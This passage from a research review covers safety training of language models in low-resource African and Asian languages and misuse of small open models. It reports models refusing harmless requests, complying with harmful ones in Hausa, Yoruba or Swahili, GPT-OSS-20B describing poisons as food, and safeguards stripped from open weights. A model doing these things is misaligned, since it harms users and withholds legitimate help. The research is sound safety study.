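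The licence applies only to the recordings it covers. Microsoft's researchers made their own Māori model from web pages and machine-translated text, without needing those recordings. The best-funded developers can therefore often work around a community's licence, while a local start-up that respects it goes without the data. Supporters of open data argue that such restrictions mainly hold back small developers. Their opponents reply that the largest companies gain most from a fully open licence, because they have the most computing power to use the data, and that the people who made the data get nothing.

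African researchers designed the NOODL licence to address both complaints by setting different terms depending on where users are. People in Africa and other developing countries may reuse and share the data, but must publish any modified dataset under the same terms. Users elsewhere must also pay royalties or provide some other benefit. A fair share is harder to work out for a model than for a copy of a dataset. If a company trains on 10,000 hours of speech in 50 languages, nobody can say exactly how much of the result came from the 200 hours of Igbo. The company might also not disclose what it trained on.

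Community control also conflicts with open weights. Suppose a language council lets a university train a model on its recordings, on condition that nobody uses the model for surveillance. If the university publishes the weights, a police force can download them and transcribe phone calls, and the council has no practical way to stop it. A community that cares most about such limits may therefore do better to keep a small specialised model unpublished and run it on its own server.

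## Safety training in languages with little data

Developers train chat models to refuse some requests, such as those for help threatening a neighbour. They first fine-tune the model on harmful requests paired with refusals and harmless requests paired with useful answers. Then they give it pairs of answers to the same request, with the better one labelled, and adjust its weights to favour that answer. Some developers also add a filter, a separate model that labels each request safe or unsafe.

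Most safety training examples are in English. *Safe at the Margins* (Lim, Khoo and colleagues, 2025) reports that other languages make up only 3% of the fine-tuning data for Meta's Llama 3. According to *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026), the imbalance persists because native speakers willing to produce such examples are expensive and slow to recruit, and because language models often refuse to translate the English examples, which are deliberately harmful.

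Safety training in English can still help in other languages, because a model stores part of what it learns in a form that several languages share. How much it helps depends on how well the model handles the language. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 50 studies selected from about 1,500. Most of these studies attribute failures to how little of the original training text is in low-resource languages. The review also points to tokenisers that break words into fragments and to a lack of examples from native speakers.

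Weak safety training can do harm in two ways. A Hausa speaker with an honest question may get a dangerous, insulting or invented answer. Someone with bad intentions may get help in Hausa that the model would refuse to give in English. A garbled answer can endanger the honest user but is of little use to a criminal, so a single safety score may not show which problem a model has.

### What happens inside the model

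*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, 2026) examined whether, in models with seven or eight billion parameters, harmful requests in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili produce the same internal pattern as harmful requests in English. For its dataset, LoDNA, native speakers corrected machine translations of harmful English requests and then rewrote each one in locally natural terms.

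Each layer of a model turns a request into a long list of numbers. The team averaged these lists over harmful English requests, did the same for harmless ones, and subtracted the second average from the first. Earlier research had linked this difference to refusal, so they call it the English refusal direction. They then calculated the same difference in each African language and measured how much of the English direction it contained:

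retained signal = (E · L) / (E · E) × 100%

E is the English difference and L is the difference in the other language. The dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results. Real lists have thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. If E is (10, 0) and L is (0.5, 6), the retained signal is 5 / 100, or 5%. The model still separates harmful from harmless requests in the other language, but in a different direction.

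In a middle layer of three models, 11 of the 12 model-language pairs retained less than 10% of the signal. The exception was Swahili in Llama, which retained 27%. Six pairs had negative values, meaning the difference pointed slightly away from the English one. The locally worded requests gave similar results, so the language seems to matter more than the cultural setting.

These figures do not measure how often the models refuse. The evidence is correlational, and a model could refuse in Hausa through some other internal pattern. The team also did not test a language that falls between English and these four, such as French, so it is unclear how much signal a language with decent safety training would retain.

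To connect the figures with behaviour, Oppong and colleagues estimated how likely the models were to produce a standard refusal phrase, and got about 1% on average. That estimate misses refusals that are worded differently or in an unexpected language. It also fits poorly with the internal measurements. Hausa retained almost none of the English signal in any of the three models, yet it had the highest chance of a refusal phrase, at 3.6%, compared with 0.2% for Swahili.

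Native speakers who read the answers found that many were repetitive, in the wrong language or in corrupted script. But Mistral also complied with a harmful request, answering in fluent Swahili, so poor comprehension cannot explain every failure.

### Refusing, complying and failing to understand

Lemofouet and colleagues report that in 2023 researchers bypassed GPT-4's refusals with 79% of harmful requests in low-resource languages, but fewer than 15% in well-resourced ones.

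Faruna (2026), in *LSR*, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, a hosted Google model, in January 2026. The model refused about 90% of harmful requests in English, 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala, a Nigerian language with about two million speakers. Each language had only 14 requests, so adjacent scores among the last four languages differ by roughly one answer. The English requests were also blunter than the others, and the program that counted refusals mainly matched English phrases, so it could have counted a refusal in Yoruba as compliance. Some gap between English and the other languages is likely, but its size is uncertain and the order of the other four means little.

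Human readers can tell whether a model gave a safe answer or simply misunderstood the request. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues, 2026) tested six models with 400 harmful requests in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. Two native speakers per language judged separately whether each answer was harmful and whether the model had understood the request. Refusal rates reached 69% in English but fell as low as zero in Yoruba, often because the models had not understood the requests. Aya 101, an older Cohere model trained on 101 languages, understood only 28% of the Yoruba requests. A low rate of harmful answers from such a model does not show whether its safety training works. Models were not reliably safe in English either, where the rate of harmful content reached 63%, compared with up to 50% in Nigerian Pidgin.

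Those six models date from 2025 or earlier. Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) tested newer ones in *AfriGuard*. They wrote harmful and harmless requests set in African countries and translated them into ten African languages, and native speakers checked the translations. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, graded 2,500 answers from each model for how well they handled the risk and, separately, for the quality of the language. The scores are out of 100.

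| Model | Safety, English | Safety, African languages | Language quality, African languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna (hosted) | 98.8 | 96.7 | 86.2 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash (hosted) | 87.8 | 82.7 | 69.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 87.5 | 68.5 | 46.8 |
| AfriqueQwen3.5 4B | 70.0 | 50.6 | 39.7 |
| Tiny Aya Global | 79.6 | 49.0 | 35.2 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 66.9 | 47.1 | 6.4 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 82.2 | 46.3 | 24.2 |
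| Qwen3.5 4B | 78.0 | 36.0 | 16.4 |

The best hosted model has nearly closed the gap, though its grader came from the same company and may have been biased towards it. The small models are far behind. In the Gemma 4 family, the phone-sized model scored five points lower than the 31-billion-parameter model in English and 22 points lower in the African languages. Translation scores show the same pattern, perhaps for the same reason.

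In many cases, a model with a low score gave an answer too garbled or incomplete to help anyone, which *AfriGuard* calls "incidental non-assistance". A low score therefore does not mean that a model usually helps with harmful requests. Such a model is of little use to malicious users or to people with legitimate questions, such as a parent asking about medicine.

A larger model can give more harmful answers than a smaller one. Neuwinger and colleagues put harmful requests to open models in up to 60 languages. On one set of translated requests, the eight-billion-parameter version of the Swiss model Apertus gave harmful answers to 10.1%, and the 70-billion-parameter version to 13.0%. The larger version may be better at complying with requests. Olmo, an American model with 32 billion parameters, gave no harmful answers to the English originals but gave them to 13.7% of the translations. Llama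 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, did worse in English, giving harmful answers to 13.0% of the originals and 5.3% of the translations.

The developer's choices seem to affect safety at least as much as model size does. *IndicSafe* (2026) collected 60,000 answers from ten models in 12 South Asian languages and rated 18.7% of them unsafe. Grok-3 gave safe answers 84% of the time, while nearly half of the answers from the Qwen and Mistral models were unsafe.

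### A model that refuses well and still misinforms

In Neuwinger and colleagues' tests, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model with about 20 billion parameters, gave harmful answers to only 0.4% of the translated requests, one of the best results, but it also refused 32% of harmless requests with similar wording. The refusal figure may be too high, because human reviewers agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels. However, the other models were tested with the same labels, and most of them refused far fewer of these requests.

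*OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B Model and Safety Alignment Issues in a Low-Resource Language* (Inuwa-Dutse, 2025) reports that GPT-OSS-20B, when used in Hausa, described two poisons common in northern Nigeria as food. It described fiya-fiya, an insecticide, as the leaf of the moringa tree, with health benefits, and shinkafar bera, a rat poison whose name means roughly "rat's rice", as an edible locust. Inuwa-Dutse also surveyed 61 people, of whom 98% knew that the products were toxic and the rest did not recognise them.

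The model also gave early May as the time to plant spaghetti. It produced a made-up history of conflict between Hausa and Fulani people over bad breath, and another answer included a demeaning proverb.

Inuwa-Dutse blames too little safety training in Hausa and a tendency to put fluency ahead of truth. In the poison examples, the transcripts suggest that the model simply guessed at Hausa words it had not learned, and so did not recognize that the questions were about poison. More refusal training would not have fixed that, but training on everyday Hausa vocabulary might, as might training the model to say when it cannot interpret a word.

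The study collects failures that one researcher found by hand, often by asking questions that assumed something false. It gives no error rate and no comparison with English, so it cannot show how often an ordinary user would get such an answer. But even a rare error of this kind could kill someone, and a test made up only of openly malicious requests would not detect it.

### Whether adapting a model weakens its refusals

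Continued pretraining and fine-tuning can make a model lose its safety training, just as they can make it lose facts. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports that two models with seven billion parameters complied with more harmful requests after fine-tuning on harmless data such as school mathematics or computer code. According to the review by Lemofouet and colleagues, the same can happen when developers train a model on a new language, even an invented one. Tiny Aya's regional versions had this problem before Cohere merged them, and the merging step in Microsoft's Chichewa project may also restore some refusals.

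Adapting a model to new languages can make it safer in those languages but less safe in English. AfriqueQwen3.5 4B is a version of Qwen3.5 4B adapted to African languages. In *AfriGuard*'s tests, it scored nearly 15 points higher than the original on safety in those languages and eight points lower in English. Oppong and colleagues also found that, of the four models they tested, an AfriqueQwen model was the most likely to comply with harmful requests in English. The adapted model probably handles requests in African languages better because it understands more of them, and it has probably lost some of its tendency to refuse harmful requests in English. Differences in how the two models learned to follow instructions may explain part of the change.

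A model that understands a language better also gives more useful answers when it complies with a harmful request. A developer should therefore test refusals in both languages, before and after adaptation, and examine harmful answers separately from garbled ones. Anyone determined to misuse an open-weight model can remove its refusals on purpose, so losing them by accident matters most to honest users and to services that run the model for the public.

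### Repairs, and what they cost

The most direct fix is to add safety examples in the language itself. Lim and colleagues tried this for Singlish, Singapore's English-based creole, which borrows from Chinese, Malay and Tamil. They fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter model on 25,000 examples built from real forum posts. The model then refused 99.6% of unsafe requests, up from 9.3%, and only 1.0% of safe requests, up from 0.2%. Its average score on general tests fell by about 3%.

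The share of toxic answers fell from 50.5% to 8.7%, a reduction of 83%. The paper's abstract gives the reduction as 99%, which is closer to the refusal rate. The remaining toxicity may be partly a measurement artefact. If 99.6% of the answers were refusals and 8.7% were toxic, at least 8.3% of all answers must have been both, perhaps because the refusals quoted the insult they were rejecting.

Without harmless examples in the second stage of training, the model refused 30.6% of safe requests. A health service that trained its assistant only on dangerous questions could find that it refuses ordinary medical questions too.

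Singlish is a favourable case, since it is close to English and Singaporeans write a lot of it online. Neuwinger and colleagues covered 44 languages by automatically generating harmful and harmless requests from shared sentence templates, which they used to train several small models. In Llama 3.1 8B, the rate of harmful answers fell from 15.9% to 2.0%, while false refusals rose from 4.5% to 5.3%. The model's score on school mathematics dropped from 84.0 to 68.5, a serious loss for a tutor. The researchers suspect that the general examples they mixed into the training data partly caused the drop.

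Safety improved almost as much in languages left out of the training set as in those included. This suggests that safety training can carry over between languages, so it may help even in languages with no safety data of their own. It may help least in languages the model barely knows.

Training meant to make small models safer can also make them more vulnerable. Lemofouet and colleagues describe a project in which small models were trained to refuse harmful requests by imitating a larger model, and the success rate of attacks rose by up to 16.6 percentage points. Ambiguous refusals in the training examples contributed to the increase, and removing them made it smaller.

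### Separate filters

A developer can add a filter without changing the main model, but existing filters also tend to work worse outside English. *UbuntuGuard* (2026), which tests filters in ten African languages, found that every family of models scored highest in English and warns that English results can overstate how well filters work in other languages. In *AfriGuard*, nearly half of the filters scored 53 or less out of 100 at telling safe from unsafe requests in African languages, where guessing would score about 50. Some missed harmful requests, while others flagged too many harmless ones.

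Safety filters built for one region do better than general ones. According to the review, SEALGuard, which covers Southeast Asian languages, was 48% better than Meta's Llama Guard at stopping harmful requests. LionGuard 2, built for the mix of languages in Singapore, did better than commercial filters across 17 tests. Its developers found that plain machine translations made the training data worse.

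*CREST* (2025) describes a cheaper method that relies on translation. Its developers grouped 100 languages by similarity and trained one filter on translated examples in 13 well-resourced ones, expecting it to work in the rest because of those similarities. For a language without an active online forum, this may be the only practical choice. Another option is to translate each request into English and filter the translation. In one study that Lemofouet and colleagues cite, this worked better than a multilingual filter in most of the low-resource languages.

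*AfriGuard* also presents a filter with 270 million parameters that competes with models up to 30 times its size. At 8 bits per weight, the filter would take up about 270 megabytes, which is small enough for many phones. Similar automated pipelines produced its training and test requests, so it may do worse on requests that people actually type.

On a server, such as one that answers mothers' questions by text message, a filter can block malicious requests and catch some dangerous answers. On a phone, it can do the same for users who leave it on, but someone who wants harmful output can run the model without it.

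### Which languages are ready for testing

Developers need a test in the language to tell whether a fix has worked. In their October 2026 readiness report, Azime and colleagues sort African languages into four levels by how feasible it is to include them in safety tests.

| Level | Number of languages | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Fully ready | 15 | Hausa, Swahili, Amharic, Yoruba, Nigerian Pidgin |
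| Mostly ready | 10 | Twi, Xhosa, Bemba |
| Emerging | 33 | Wolof, Lingala, Tigrinya |
| Foundational support needed | All others, roughly 2,000 | Wolaytta, Tigré |

The ranking is based on how much text a language has in FineWeb2, how well Google's Gemini translates into it, how many people speak it, and whether a country where they live has a national AI policy. Only 12 of Africa's 54 countries had one. Languages missing from FLORES-200, a standard collection of translated sentences, are automatically placed in the bottom level, except Nigerian Pidgin. The order within the top three levels is debatable because a national policy may help with funding and oversight but does little to make testing possible.

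"Fully ready" means that researchers could build a good test. It does not measure how safely models behave. Hausa is in the top level, but gpt-oss-20b recommended rat poison in Hausa.

Most of the other languages lack several things needed for a test. Researchers usually start by machine-translating the requests, but machine translation is poor or unavailable for these languages. They then need native speakers to correct the requests and agree on which ones are harmful. *AfriGuard* used three native speakers for each language. Researchers also need people to grade the answers, because automated graders are least reliable in the languages they were trained on least.

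Models' limited ability in these languages is another obstacle. When Azime and colleagues prompted GPT-4o in Fon, Tigrinya or Bambara, it often replied in another language, usually English. A refusal test on such a model would mostly measure whether it understood the question.

The levels are not hard limits. *AfriGuard* includes Wolof, from the "emerging" group, and Faruna tested Igala, which FLORES-200 does not cover. But the Igala test has 14 requests that rely on one researcher's knowledge of the language, and Faruna says native speakers still need to review them.

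## Fraud, abuse and propaganda with small models

Many harmful uses of AI do not require a very capable model. A scam message only has to sound plausible, and a cloned voice only has to pass for a relative on a bad phone line. Small models can do some of this, and anyone who runs an open one at home can remove its safeguards. How much this worsens fraud, sexual abuse and propaganda depends on what else these schemes require and whether the people behind them already had equally effective tools.

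### How little computing a campaign needs

Puri (2026), of the American research organisation RAND, estimated in *Small models, big threats* how much computing open models would need to carry out several kinds of digital attack. Puri counts models of up to 30 billion parameters as small, three times the usual limit.

The study first measures how fast such models are improving. Hugging Face used to run a leaderboard that scored open language models on six tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and following instructions. Puri downloaded the results for more than 5,000 models, averaged each model's scores, and looked up its creation date. For each date, Puri took the models that had reached a given average and found the 25th percentile of their sizes. For an average of 35 out of 100, that size fell about tenfold in a year.

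This may overstate the progress. Developers can tune a model to do well on public tests without making it more useful, as Puri acknowledges. The measure also depends on what people upload. Suppose ten models have reached a score of 35, one with seven billion parameters and nine with 70 billion. If they are listed from smallest to largest, the size a quarter of the way up is 70 billion. If hobbyists upload ten variants of the smallest model, that figure falls to seven billion, even though nobody has made a small model better.

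The data are also old. Puri's references date from about May 2025, Hugging Face retired the leaderboard that year, and the best model on it averaged only 52. Newer models follow the same trend, though. Alibaba's small models, for example, have improved on African mathematics questions.

Puri then took four past schemes and broke each one into the text, images and audio that a model would have to produce.

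| Scheme | Past case | What the model produces |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing (fraudulent emails) | Ubiquiti, an American company that lost over $46 million in 2015 | About ten emails to each of 1,000 employees in two weeks |
| Propaganda | A network of automated Twitter accounts around the Brexit referendum | About 65,000 posts from 13,000 accounts in two weeks |
| Sexual images made without consent | DeepNude, an app from 2019 | About 100,000 images over one to three months |
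| Voice fraud | Phone calls that imitate a relative | A spoken reply within one or two seconds |

Puri measured how much work each piece of content took on a V100, an older Nvidia data-centre chip, and repeated the calculation for many message lengths, time spans and model sizes. Puri also raised the upper estimates tenfold to cover tasks that the simulation left out, such as researching the victims. Even then, ten V100s would provide more computing power than the upper estimate for any campaign, and a buyer could get them second-hand for a few thousand dollars. A single V100 or a high-end Apple computer would be enough for much of the estimated range.

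A Raspberry Pi can generate 65,000 propaganda posts in two weeks. At 75 tokens each, the posts total 4.9 million tokens, which requires about four tokens a second.

But computing power did not limit these schemes. The Ubiquiti fraud and the Brexit accounts came before language models that could have written the messages. The propagandists needed 13,000 accounts, each posting only about five times, and a model does not supply accounts. The phishing simulation assumes that the attacker has already broken into the company's email, which is arguably the hard part. The voice simulation leaves out any training needed to imitate a particular person.

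Hosted models are cheap as well. Puri compares GPT-4, which cost $120 per million output tokens in early 2023, with its successor GPT-4.1, which cost about 15 times less. At GPT-4.1's price of $8 per million, all 65,000 posts would cost about $40. A local model saves a propagandist very little money, so its main attraction is that no provider can read the requests or close the account.

### The comparison with ordinary work

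Puri argues that a government that restricted computing power to stop such campaigns would also stop legitimate work. Puri estimated that five common uses of AI each need more computing power than any of the attacks.

The figures in the study's own appendices do not support so strong a claim. Generating text takes roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. At Puri's upper limits, the propaganda campaign consists of 100,000 posts of 100 tokens, written by a model with 30 billion parameters:

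100,000 × 100 × 2 × 30 billion = 6 × 10¹⁷ operations

The first two rows below apply this formula to the lowest and highest values that Puri used. The others are Puri's estimates.

| Task | Trillions of operations |
|---|---|
| Propaganda campaign | 10,000 to 600,000 |
| Phishing campaign | 1,000 to 750,000 |
| Transcribing calls, 20 staff for 8 hours | 10 to 100 |
| Detecting phishing, 1,000 staff for 8 hours | 100 to 1,000 |
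| Recognising objects from a car, 4 hours | 10,000 to 100,000 |
| Predicting the structures of 559 proteins | 100,000 to 1 million |
| Training a recommendation engine | 1 million to 10 million |

By these figures, both campaigns need more computing than a day of call-centre transcription, and nearly always more than a day of phishing detection. Puri's estimate for phishing detection is too low, because a thousand employees who each get 100 emails of 100 tokens receive ten million tokens, not 800,000. With the correct figure, phishing detection takes about 10,000 trillion operations, which is still near the bottom of the range for the campaigns. Only training the recommendation engine clearly needs more computing than both campaigns.

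Puri's conclusion about policy still holds, because it requires only that the two kinds of work overlap in how much computing they use. The protein predictions, which Puri treats as a typical academic experiment, take about as much computing as the larger propaganda campaigns. A limit low enough to stop the propagandists would also stop the biologists, which is one reason legal thresholds based on computing don't cover small models.

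### Whether small models are convincing enough

Puri's estimates are based on the assumption that a model with under 30 billion parameters is capable enough, which Puri concedes nobody has fully proved. The evidence is fairly strong for faces and voices. In one experiment that Puri cites, people could pick out faces generated by StyleGAN2, a model with under a billion parameters, only about 60% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. In another, listeners did about as well with synthetic speech, some of it from models with under ten million parameters. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which listeners mistook cloned voices for the real speaker 80% of the time.

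The evidence on phishing emails is less direct. Claude 3.5, a hosted Anthropic model, wrote emails that deceived people as effectively as emails by human experts. Puri links this to small models by noting that several open models of up to 32 billion parameters have since overtaken Claude 3.5 on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers. A higher ranking there doesn't show that a model is equally good at deception.

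The evidence on political persuasion is better. In *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) had 24 language models each write three messages on each of ten American political issues, 720 in total. They measured how far each model's messages moved opinion in a randomised survey experiment with 25,982 people. Persuasiveness rose roughly with the logarithm of a model's size, so going from seven billion parameters to 70 billion adds about as much persuasiveness as going from 0.7 billion to seven billion. The largest models were barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size or smaller. According to Puri, open models with as few as seven billion parameters did as well as many larger ones.

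The larger models had a small advantage, mostly because they wrote coherently and stayed on topic. Once a model can do that, extra size seems to add little.

However, this test used single written messages. A scam or recruitment effort is often a conversation that lasts for days, and Bengio and colleagues report that people find AI content more persuasive when they interact with the system for longer and in more personal ways. Small models may do worse in these conversations, which require remembering what the other person said and adapting to it. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, cites an experiment in which a seven-billion-parameter model was worse than larger ones at changing its persuasive style when instructed.

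In another experiment described in the same survey, further training for persuasion got around this, allowing a smaller open model to match or outperform a much larger leading one. That result fits the pattern in speech recognition and translation. It also means that testing a model as released may understate what it could do after further training.

These experiments measured what people believed shortly after reading or hearing something. Whether a campaign changes an election result or steals people's money also depends on how many people it reaches, whether they trust the source and what they already think. Bengio and colleagues note that evidence on AI persuasion outside the laboratory is still limited, and that distribution costs and the difficulty of changing minds may keep the effects small.

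### Sexual images and open image models

The clearest evidence that criminals prefer open models concerns sexual images of children. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds such material online and works to remove it, reports in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* that its analysts confirmed 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos in 2025. These came from 491 reports, compared with 193 reports the year before. The number of videos rose from 13 to 3,443.

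The two-year total of 15,036 implies about 7,000 items in 2024, so the overall increase was about 15%, and the number of still images must have fallen by about a third. The foundation's analysts believe that people who made this material may have moved from images to video after developers released several open video models in 2025, though the foundation doesn't record which model made an item. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the number of still images has since risen, with the foundation finding 6,310 in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025.

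These counts depend on where analysts looked and what the public reported. They don't include material that people keep offline or share over encrypted connections, so the true number must be higher. A rise in the count could also be partly due to better searching.

The Internet Watch Foundation's *Harm without limits* (2026) calls open-source systems "the tool of choice" for offenders, who can run them privately, adapt them and avoid any content filter. Its analysts have seen offenders on hidden forums warn each other against hosted models, because a provider could keep records and identify them. Some forums ban members who use hosted models for this purpose. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) also reports that modified open image models have become the most common tools for making such imagery.

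The forum discussions are unusually direct evidence of marginal risk. Offenders could choose between hosted and open models, and many chose open ones because nobody could monitor their use. If all image models had been hosted, at least some of these people would have had to take a greater risk of arrest or do without. The models' small size also matters because it lets people run and adapt them on ordinary home computers.

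Synthetic images harm real children because offenders adapt models to imitate particular people, including known victims of earlier abuse. Survivors describe this as losing control over their own past again. In 2025, girls appeared in 97% of the AI-generated images for which the foundation recorded the victim's sex.

Adults and classmates are also targets. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, in which 2.2% said that someone had made sexual images of them without consent. In South Korea in 2024, networks on the messaging service Telegram spread thousands of such images of people from more than 200 schools, universities and military units. More than 80% of the people arrested were teenagers, according to the Internet Watch Foundation. Many people make such images with a simple app and never handle a model themselves. The app's operator may run an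 open model on a server, but reports seldom identify the model.

DeepNude is an exception. It used a variant of pix2pix, a light image model that ordinary hardware can run. People downloaded it more than 95,000 times in the first week, and after the original code repository closed, copies appeared on other sites. Puri writes that clones still contribute to sexual blackmail. This is a well-documented case of a small specialised model causing serious harm, but the model was specialised for abuse. It has little in common with a Luganda speech recogniser or a Kinyarwanda word list, which cannot generate images of people.

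Anyone with the weights of an open image model can switch off its filter, so developers have to act before release. Bengio and colleagues describe removing sexual content from the training data as an increasingly promising way to make sexual images harder to produce. A determined person can still add the missing material later, but casual users no longer get such images immediately.

### How often anyone knows which model was used

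Investigators of fraud and hacking can seldom say which model an attacker used, and Puri acknowledges that public reports rarely disclose it. This makes the best-known statistics hard to interpret. The FBI put losses from fraudulent business emails at $2.9 billion in 2023, but that figure covers all such fraud, whether or not it involved AI. The security company SlashNext counted 1,265% more phishing incidents over the year to September 2023. ChatGPT spread during that time, while small local models were still weak and awkward to use. If AI drove the increase, hosted models probably contributed more than local ones.

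A quarter of American adults told the security company McAfee that they had experienced an AI voice scam or knew someone who had. Puri's appendix describes this as voice fraud "affecting" about a quarter of Americans, but the figure includes people who only knew a victim, so the share of victims must be smaller. None of the three figures separates open models from hosted ones.

The same difficulty arises with the recent rise in cyberattacks. In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. It attributed the rise to attackers combining automated hacking software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", as quoted in Martin (2026), *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. The resellers sell unauthorised access to hosted models, so the agency blames both open and hosted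 models, and it does not say how many attacks involved each.

Open models used in attacks are not necessarily small. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) quotes Eric Loui, an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike, who said that attackers do well with older open models because "the safeguards are easy to overcome". The article's example is DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose best-known models have hundreds of billions of parameters and need a server. Loui also described an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina in which an agent with very general instructions found and exploited a weakness within 90 minutes, but the article does not name the model.

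The agency's view of the marginal risk is fairly reassuring. It found that the attackers exploited only known weaknesses, and Martin quotes it as saying that their tools gave them "no new capability the typical threat actor would have access to". The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but standard security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. That is less reassuring for a small hospital or charity without a security team, which may have escaped so far only because it was not worth an attacker's time. More advanced hacking is a separate question, because it requires a much more capable model.

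Public cases give a skewed picture because OpenAI can see what its users do, and has announced that it closed hackers' accounts, while nobody holds such records for a model on someone's laptop. Casper and colleagues add that users have modified thousands of open text models to disable their safeguards, and that researchers have found variants built for malicious tasks. This shows that such models are available and that people want them, but not how people use them. Some users only want to write violent fiction, while others may want to defraud people.

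The shortage of confirmed cases involving small language models is weak evidence that they do little harm, and equally weak evidence that they already drive fraud.

### What fluent text in smaller languages adds

Speakers of low-resource languages have had some protection from foreign scammers, who could not write to them convincingly. Broken isiZulu, for example, makes a scam message easy to recognise. A model that writes the language well removes that protection, as does a good translator. Local criminals already know the language, so AI most helps outsiders who want to reach new victims, such as a gang abroad or a foreign government that pays for propaganda.

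Text quality matters, and most small models still write poorly in low-resource languages. In the *AfriGuard* tests, the phone-sized version of Gemma 4 wrote far worse in African languages than the best hosted model. Hackenburg and colleagues found that coherence accounts for most of the difference in persuasiveness between models, and small models are often incoherent in these languages. The finding that a seven-billion-parameter model persuades as well as a much larger one in English therefore probably doesn't hold in Wolof.

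Specialisation narrows that gap. Adapting a small Qwen model to African languages more than doubled its score for language quality. The same improvement can help a teacher write a usable lesson plan and a scammer write a more believable message. A developer can't separate these uses by training the model to refuse, because a fraudulent message may look innocent. Puri points out that the script for a telephone scam can sound like ordinary telemarketing. A hosted model may write the message too, for the same reason, and at present would usually write it better, but its provider could notice thousands of similar requests from one account.

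A harmful message may also stay online longer in a language with few moderators. On an English-language platform, automated filters and human reviewers catch some of the fraud and incitement. The filters are less reliable in African languages, and a company that employs few Hausa speakers has few people who can correct the filters' mistakes in Hausa. A scam that stays online for a week instead of an hour can reach far more people, even if it is no better written.

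It is unclear how far this has happened, because the best evidence comes from other settings. Puri's text cases are American and British, and the voice model in the simulation speaks English. The persuasion experiment concerned American politics. Neither the four schemes that Puri simulated nor the two cyberattack reports involve a model adapted to a low-resource language. Such cases would be hard to detect, however, because the languages with the fewest moderators probably also have the fewest people investigating online fraud and recording which tools fraudsters use.

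Cloned voices could matter more than text in places where many people cannot read easily. The speech model that Puri tested belongs to Meta's MMS family, which can already generate speech in more than a thousand languages, though in a standard voice rather than a chosen person's. Voice cloning in a small language would need good-quality recordings. Collections such as Malawi's Chichewa audio can improve speech recognition, but they could also help people clone voices more convincingly, so the collections' owners have a reason to control access to recordings of identifiable speakers.

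### Small models as moderators

The same kinds of models can help find abuse. One example is the small hate speech detector for Nigerian Twitter. Detection suits a small specialised model because the model only has to classify messages, which doesn't require broad knowledge or the ability to write Hausa well.

Suppose a platform receives 100,000 Hausa posts a day, of which 1,000 are scams, and employs three moderators who can each read 500. If they read posts at random, they will find about 15 scams. A filter that catches 70% of the scams and wrongly flags 1% of the other posts would send the moderators 700 scams and 990 harmless posts. That is slightly more than they can read, and they would find about 620 scams. If the filter flagged posts at random, they would still find only about 15.

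Text filters cannot detect cloned voices, and tools for spotting synthetic media are less reliable. Bengio and colleagues report that deepfake detectors do about 50% worse on real cases than on the usual tests. Warning labels raised people's success rate at recognising AI-generated videos from 10.7% to only 21.6%. Developers can build a hidden watermark into everything a model produces, but skilled users can remove it, most easily from an open model.

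Detecting scams may therefore work better than detecting AI-generated content. A message that urges someone to send money to a new account is suspicious no matter who wrote it, and a small model on the recipient's phone could flag it without sending private messages to a company. For calls, this depends on how well the phone's speech recognition works. It might catch the important phrases in Luganda but would miss most of them in Ikposo, where even the fine-tuned recognisers did badly.

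If such a filter were published, scammers could download it and reword their messages until it let them through. A platform that wants to protect Hausa speakers may therefore do best with a small, specialised model that it keeps private. Few smaller platforms could afford to build their own, so they would need another way to get the model, such as a contract with the platform that owns it.

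## Whether dangerous capabilities reach small open models

The most serious fears about AI concern attacks that require much more capability than scams or fake images, mainly attacks with biological weapons or on computer networks. Some people think small open models will make these attacks harder to prevent. They argue that leading models have abilities that could help someone cause severe harm, that open-weight models gain the same abilities within months, and that models small enough for a home computer gain them soon afterwards. They add that users can remove the safeguards, so each release gives attackers something they did not have before. Any step in this argument could be wrong, and the evidence supports it better for the largest open models than for small ones.

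### What leading models can do

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests leading models for dangerous capabilities. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, these models now outperform PhD-level experts at writing laboratory protocols, working out why an experiment failed, and answering open-ended questions in chemistry and biology. In cybersecurity, they could do apprentice-level tasks in 2023, and in 2025 they could do some tasks that typically require ten years' experience.

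AISI also estimates the length of hacking tasks that models can complete reliably, measured by the time a human expert would need. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI found in February 2026 that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and that newer models have since beaten that projection. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a list of research priorities from more than 100 contributors, states that new models have already raised the number of vulnerabilities found in some critical software by over 1,000%.

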